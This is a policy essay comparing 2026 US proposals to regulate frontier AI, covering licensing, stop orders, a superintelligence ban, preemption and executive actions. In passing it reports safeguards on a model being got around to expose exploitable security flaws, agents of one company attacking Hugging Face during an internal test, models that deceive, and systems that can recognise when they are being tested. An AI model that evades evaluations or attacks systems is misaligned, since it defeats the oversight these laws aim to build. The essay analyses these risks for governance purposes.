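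*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. As of September 14, no text was public. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests or how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. This proposal had the most powerful backers of any in 2026, since Thune controls the Senate's schedule and Cruz chairs the committee that would handle the bill.

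### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. People who violated the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

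After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get the agency's final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced products if they admit they are losing control. Casar said no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

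The summary gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either is banned. One covers AI that can equal or surpass human thinking "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. One of the best models on sale in late 2026 matches specialists in programming, mathematics and computer security, and does competent work in law, medicine and translation. It is not superintelligence in the usual sense, because it does not outperform the best humans at virtually everything.

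Under the sponsors' definition, the model probably qualifies, because it only has to match people across a broad range of tasks. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with a leading expert or an average adult. If it is with an average adult, much older models might qualify too. A company also could not avoid the definition by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, because a prosecutor could call getting around such safeguards an easy modification. In June, as Roll Call reported, Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which then identified security flaws and showed how to exploit them.

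The other definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which is much closer to what Sanders says he fears. No model on sale appears able to do that. But the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, which current models have.

If the statute follows the summary, the ban would cover products that many millions of people already use, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and praised medical breakthroughs, so he presumably does not intend this. Courts can also strike down criminal laws too vague to give fair warning. The sponsors could raise the threshold to AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. That would make the law clearer, but the ban might take effect too late, since a company could build such a system before anyone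 had measured its abilities.

Trump meanwhile argued for speed. He told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, did not endorse the ban, asking instead for "a more measured approach".

### After the November election

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take over in January, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer. They will choose the committee chairs, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can still veto bills. Because the current Congress has so little time left, the proposals of November and December are mostly starting points for negotiation in the next one.

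Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the first of these, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19 and a full discussion draft on December 2. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, either internally or to customers. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which seems stricter than the recklessness standard in the Hawley–Murphy bill.

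The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the bill, CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop models. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. In September, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed to senators a limit on computing power for AI research, which would fit under this clause. An earlier bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track AI systems' ability to do AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

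Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3. In September, he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves. He also liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. His bill would set up a full licensing system that required approval before any advanced model could be released.

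Trahan has meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, though she says they are still talking. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a point that the summaries and articles named above do not cover.

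| Bill, sponsors and status | Who tests | Who can block a model | Internal use | State law | Liability | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version (3 R, 3 D); introduced July 23 | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days, in emergencies | Covered | Preempts state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Fines up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Frameworks and audits after one year; verifiers later |
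| Kill switch bill (1 D, 1 R); introduced July 23 | — | Homeland Security, in emergencies | — | — | Fines up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | — |
| Senate draft (2 R, 1 D); no public text by mid-September | In dispute | Federal government, subject to court challenge | — | Preempts state AI laws | Duty of care | — |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (1 independent, 1 D); unveiled September 23 | New federal agency | New agency, which must approve every release | Covered | — | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Pause first, until the agency has rules |
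| SAFE AI Act (2 D, 1 R); discussion draft, December 2 | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Covered | Keeps stronger state laws | Developers liable for harm to third parties; civil penalties | Stop orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act (1 D); introduced December 3 | Independent verifiers | Commerce regulator, which must approve every release | — | Keeps stronger state laws | — | — |
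| FRONTIER Act, revised version (1 D); public by early December | Independent verifiers | Federal government | — | Keeps stronger state laws | — | — |

### Licensing, stop orders or a ban

In practice, a license and a stop order differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. The July FRONTIER Act lets a company release a model unless the Secretary can show that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, while the MONITOR Act requires the company to wait for approval.

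Supporters of stop orders can argue that most releases are harmless and that a government short of experts should spend its time on the few that are not. An agency that must approve every release could delay useful products for months and favor companies with large legal departments or good political connections. The July bill's time limits and court review would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes.

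The case for licensing is that a stop order may come too late, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers. The government also knows less about a new model than the company that built it, and licensing puts the burden on the company. Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, so companies might get published criteria instead of case-by-case pressure. But a license for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem better because its tests come before internal deployment.

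Sanders and Casar's argument for a ban is hard to answer if one accepts their premise. Licensing depends on tests that can show whether a model is safe. If a system is more capable than its examiners and can tell when they are testing it, passing the test is little evidence that it is safe, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. Critics usually reply that a ban in one country would only let another country take the lead. The bill would make a worldwide ban the aim of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to that.

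### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Between June and December, the proposals moved from a federal ceiling, which stops states from going beyond federal rules, toward a floor, which lets them. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development in general, the July bill would have preempted only those on three functions, and the three bills under consideration in December would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

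The ceiling makes the most sense for the July bill's narrow subject, because a second audit of the same model under slightly different rules adds cost without necessarily adding safety. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in biological and nuclear defense that no company can replicate. Most states lack these too, so a single strong federal regulator might catch more problems than several weak ones.

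Supporters of a floor doubt that the federal regulator would be strong, or that Congress would update the law when it went out of date. A ceiling would stop states from fixing mistakes in the federal rules until Congress acted again. The existing state laws also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a company that complies with one has already done much of what the others require. A patchwork could become a concern if more states pass laws, but that possibility is a weak reason to preempt these three now.

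The federal floor has some Republican support. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs's office, Maloy said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". But she is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three December bills. Obernolte originally wanted preemption from a Democratic partner, and Thune and Cruz's draft also included it. Democrats can now write a House bill without preemption, but they may have to restore some of it to get 60 votes in the Senate.

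## Whether Congress can keep pace with the President and the companies

While members of Congress drafted and redrafted these bills, the Trump administration made AI policy through executive orders, export controls and agreements with the companies. Many people in Washington conclude that Congress is too slow to govern a technology that changes every few months. The administration's record partly supports this view, but its most forceful action relied on a law Congress had passed eight years earlier.

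### What the administration did

The December 2025 order against state AI laws relies on lawsuits and funding conditions because a president has no general power to override state laws. The order (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States with listed laws would lose some of their BEAD broadband money, which Cruz had also tried to use as leverage before the 99–1 vote. For a more lasting solution, the order called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws.

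In early June 2026 Trump signed an order on early government access to frontier models. He had dropped a stricter draft two weeks before, after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final version invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed 90. Tech Policy Press quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", although some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked a permit system without one.

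Less than two weeks later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans, and restored them on July 1. Later in June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

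The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for early access in early August but did not publish it. In September, Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the government tests frontier models, as *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

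On September 29 the heads of the leading companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start".

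Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He described its task mainly as keeping America in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. In early December the force got the six companies to agree to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

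### Licensing without a licensing law

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats this arrangement as licensing in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* had argued in August 2026 that the framework was voluntary "in name only". A company that refuses to share a model knows that the Commerce Department can later block its release, as it blocked Anthropic's.

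The evidence is one forced withdrawal, one restricted launch and a framework that outsiders cannot read, which is not enough to establish that officials approve every release. But companies do not know where the limits are either, so they have good reason to ask officials before releasing a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June ban followed a report from Amazon, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. It adds that the government's relationship with Anthropic was already so bad that nobody could tell whether safety was the motive. Defenders of the administration can answer that the ban lasted 19 days and needed no new agency, while Congress has been discussing frontier AI since 2023.

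### How slow Congress is

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which barely covers internal tests, ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This illustrates the usual worry that AI capabilities change within months, so a law that describes today's models will soon be out of date.

A law can require companies to report incidents or admit inspectors without describing their models, and those duties work just as well for a model ten times as capable. The threshold for deciding which models to cover becomes outdated much sooner. A Tech Policy Press article on the unpublished framework recommends using computing power only as a first screen and letting officials update the criteria. S. 2938 does not let officials do this, but another bill could.

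The claim that statutes take years is harder to rebut. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Van Hollen says the Senate "moves like a glacier".

Congress can move faster after a crisis. Solender recalls that after the Capitol attack and the start of the pandemic, the Congress of 2021–22 passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. President Biden signed the gun law a month after the Uvalde school shooting. A month is too short to design a testing system for frontier models, so in a crisis members would probably pass a bill that had already been drafted. That is one reason to write detailed bills in 2026 even if they fail. But waiting for a crisis is a poor way to handle the risk of losing control of AI, because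 the first serious case might be irreversible.

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, and members attach measures to it that would never get a vote on their own. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AI more advanced than any that exists today. In early December 2026, members wanted to add stricter controls on AI chips to the next one. A Washington Sun report that week was headlined *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Using the defense bill spares members from competing for time on the crowded Senate calendar, but they still need the President's approval.

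The President can act in days, as he did against Anthropic. But the Commerce Department's authority over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. Where Trump had no suitable statute, he got only an order that companies may ignore and an accord that had no dates for its first two months. Executive orders are also easy to undo, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's. Congress therefore does not have to match the President's speed, as long as it has already passed a law that lets someone else act quickly in an emergency.

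### Dating the SAFE AI Act

Even if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, most of its duties may start too late. They would not begin until 18 months after the President signs the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the President signed it on July 1, 2027, those duties would start on January 1, 2029.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published new forecasts in November 2026 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. If they are right, the government's evaluators would start work at least a year after the companies had automated the research that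 the bill is meant to slow down. For the duties to start by the end of 2027, the President would have had to sign the bill by the end of June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and before the bill existed.

The forecast could easily be wrong. Before the November update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. An estimate that moves this far in one update can move back, and if the earlier estimates were right, the duties might well start in time.

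The Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately get the power to halt dangerous models, which helps under any forecast of AI progress. But until the evaluators started work, the Secretary would often have to rely on a company to disclose a danger it had created. Some of the companies' duties could start much sooner. The companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, and reporting a serious incident takes even less preparation. A long delay is easier to justify for setting up a federal testing staff and writing safety standards.

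### Information and money

The administration and the companies know far more than Congress about frontier models. Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had to request a briefing on a testing framework that already affected product launches. Committees can compel testimony, and in December 2026 they were using this power vigorously, though on a different subject. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions in both chambers about whether its chips had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues expected subpoenas for Nvidia's board.

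Commerce Secretary Lutnick was supposed to testify about Nvidia in public on December 10. He instead agreed to a closed-door interview with the Senate Banking Committee (Zimmermann, 2026, *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview*), so the public will not hear any answers the senators get. Subpoenas work best for establishing what has already happened. They are less useful for learning what a model will be able to do next month, because a committee must know what to ask for and have staff who understand the reply. Van Hollen wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

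Money is another reason for pessimism. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It opposes state-by-state regulation and the candidates who favor it. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Industry also lost the moratorium fight in 2025. Money probably matters most in persuading members not to act on a bill, since there is little record of who stopped a bill that never got a vote.

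### Buying speed with executive power

The obvious way to make a law fast enough is to let officials decide when to test, restrict or halt a model. But this gives more power to the administration, whose use of power is one of the main reasons people want a law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It prefers the voluntary tests that CAISI already runs, which need no new legislation.

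This is a serious objection to a badly written licensing law. It is a weaker reason to have no law, because the administration found a choke point in June without one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Hawley welcomed the government's informal testing but told reporters he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Lawmakers drafting a bill could usefully ask which limits on the executive would hold without making it too slow.

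Senate confirmation lets senators reject an unsuitable regulator, but they vote only once, before the regulator has decided anything. Clayton's intelligence post requires confirmation, though that vote is about who should coordinate intelligence agencies. Senators have no separate vote on who should chair a task force that supervises AI companies. Congress could create a regulator's post by statute and require confirmation for it.

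Reporting duties take almost no time. Congress could require officials to send it the testing criteria and explain every order that restricts a model, in classified form where necessary. Schumer would then not have needed to write his letter. These reports would not stop a bad order, but members would learn of it while they could still act.

Court review protects a company only if the court can act in time. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Even with full review, Anthropic's models might have been available again before a judge ruled. Review is still useful because officials who expect to defend an order in court have a reason to collect evidence before issuing it. If judges treat the output of language models as protected speech, the First Amendment may also require clear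 criteria and quick decisions, with the burden of proof on the government.

An **expiry date** is the most effective way to keep a delegated power temporary. Without one, Congress generally needs a new law to take the power back, and the President can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. If a power expires automatically, the President has to persuade Congress to renew it. An expiry date has this effect only when Congress controls renewal. Presidents can renew national emergencies on their own, and have renewed the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

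If powers expire automatically, a deadlocked Congress could let a needed one lapse during a crisis. A reasonable compromise is to have individual orders expire after weeks, as in the July FRONTIER Act, and the whole program after several years, as in S. 2938.

### The case against legislating

Three Republicans argued in September 2026 against new rules, or at least against passing them soon, for different reasons. Trump called the danger a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". His claim about the government's power, which is a claim about statutes, has some truth in it, since the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5. But a government that thought the danger imaginary would have had little reason to do that. Trump does not object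 to all AI legislation. He wants Congress to preempt state laws and to make "Super Intelligence" the official name for AI. Earlier in the year, his White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP.

House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the warnings overstated, but he mainly argued that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. He also said that companies "can self-police" and can slow down if they want to. Of the main proposals in Congress, only Sanders and Casar's would halt development in general, so his argument about a moratorium is a weak one against incident reports or audits. Self-policing is also limited because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and a joint slowdown would face obstacles under antitrust law.

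Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and wanted the industry to start something like a Manhattan Project to work out its own rules. Congress could then write some of them into law, with consequences for companies that break them. Letting the industry go first has advantages, since nobody yet knows which safety practices work best and the companies have most of the experts. But companies can delay rules they do not want unless Congress sets a deadline after which it will write the rules itself. Tillis is retiring, so he will not be in Congress to press for turning the industry's rules into law.

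### A committee for AI

Several Democrats want Congress to reorganize itself before it writes new laws. In late September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ted Lieu has privately proposed one for the House. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Schumer and Van Hollen. He wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), which would leave them four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

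Van Hollen proposed a joint House-Senate committee, since AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate. He would also move existing bipartisan bills immediately (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an agenda for January. Schumer's approach avoids the weeks it takes to appoint members and hire staff, but it leaves AI divided among chairs who may each want to write their own bill.

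A new committee would help most by keeping Congress informed, because it could keep a technical staff and follow one subject all year. It would do little about the Senate's 60-vote rule, and many select committees can only investigate and recommend. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, had much more power. It could send its own bills to both chambers, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed" about a technology that was mostly secret. Congress abolished it in 1977, after critics complained that it had become too close to the nuclear industry.
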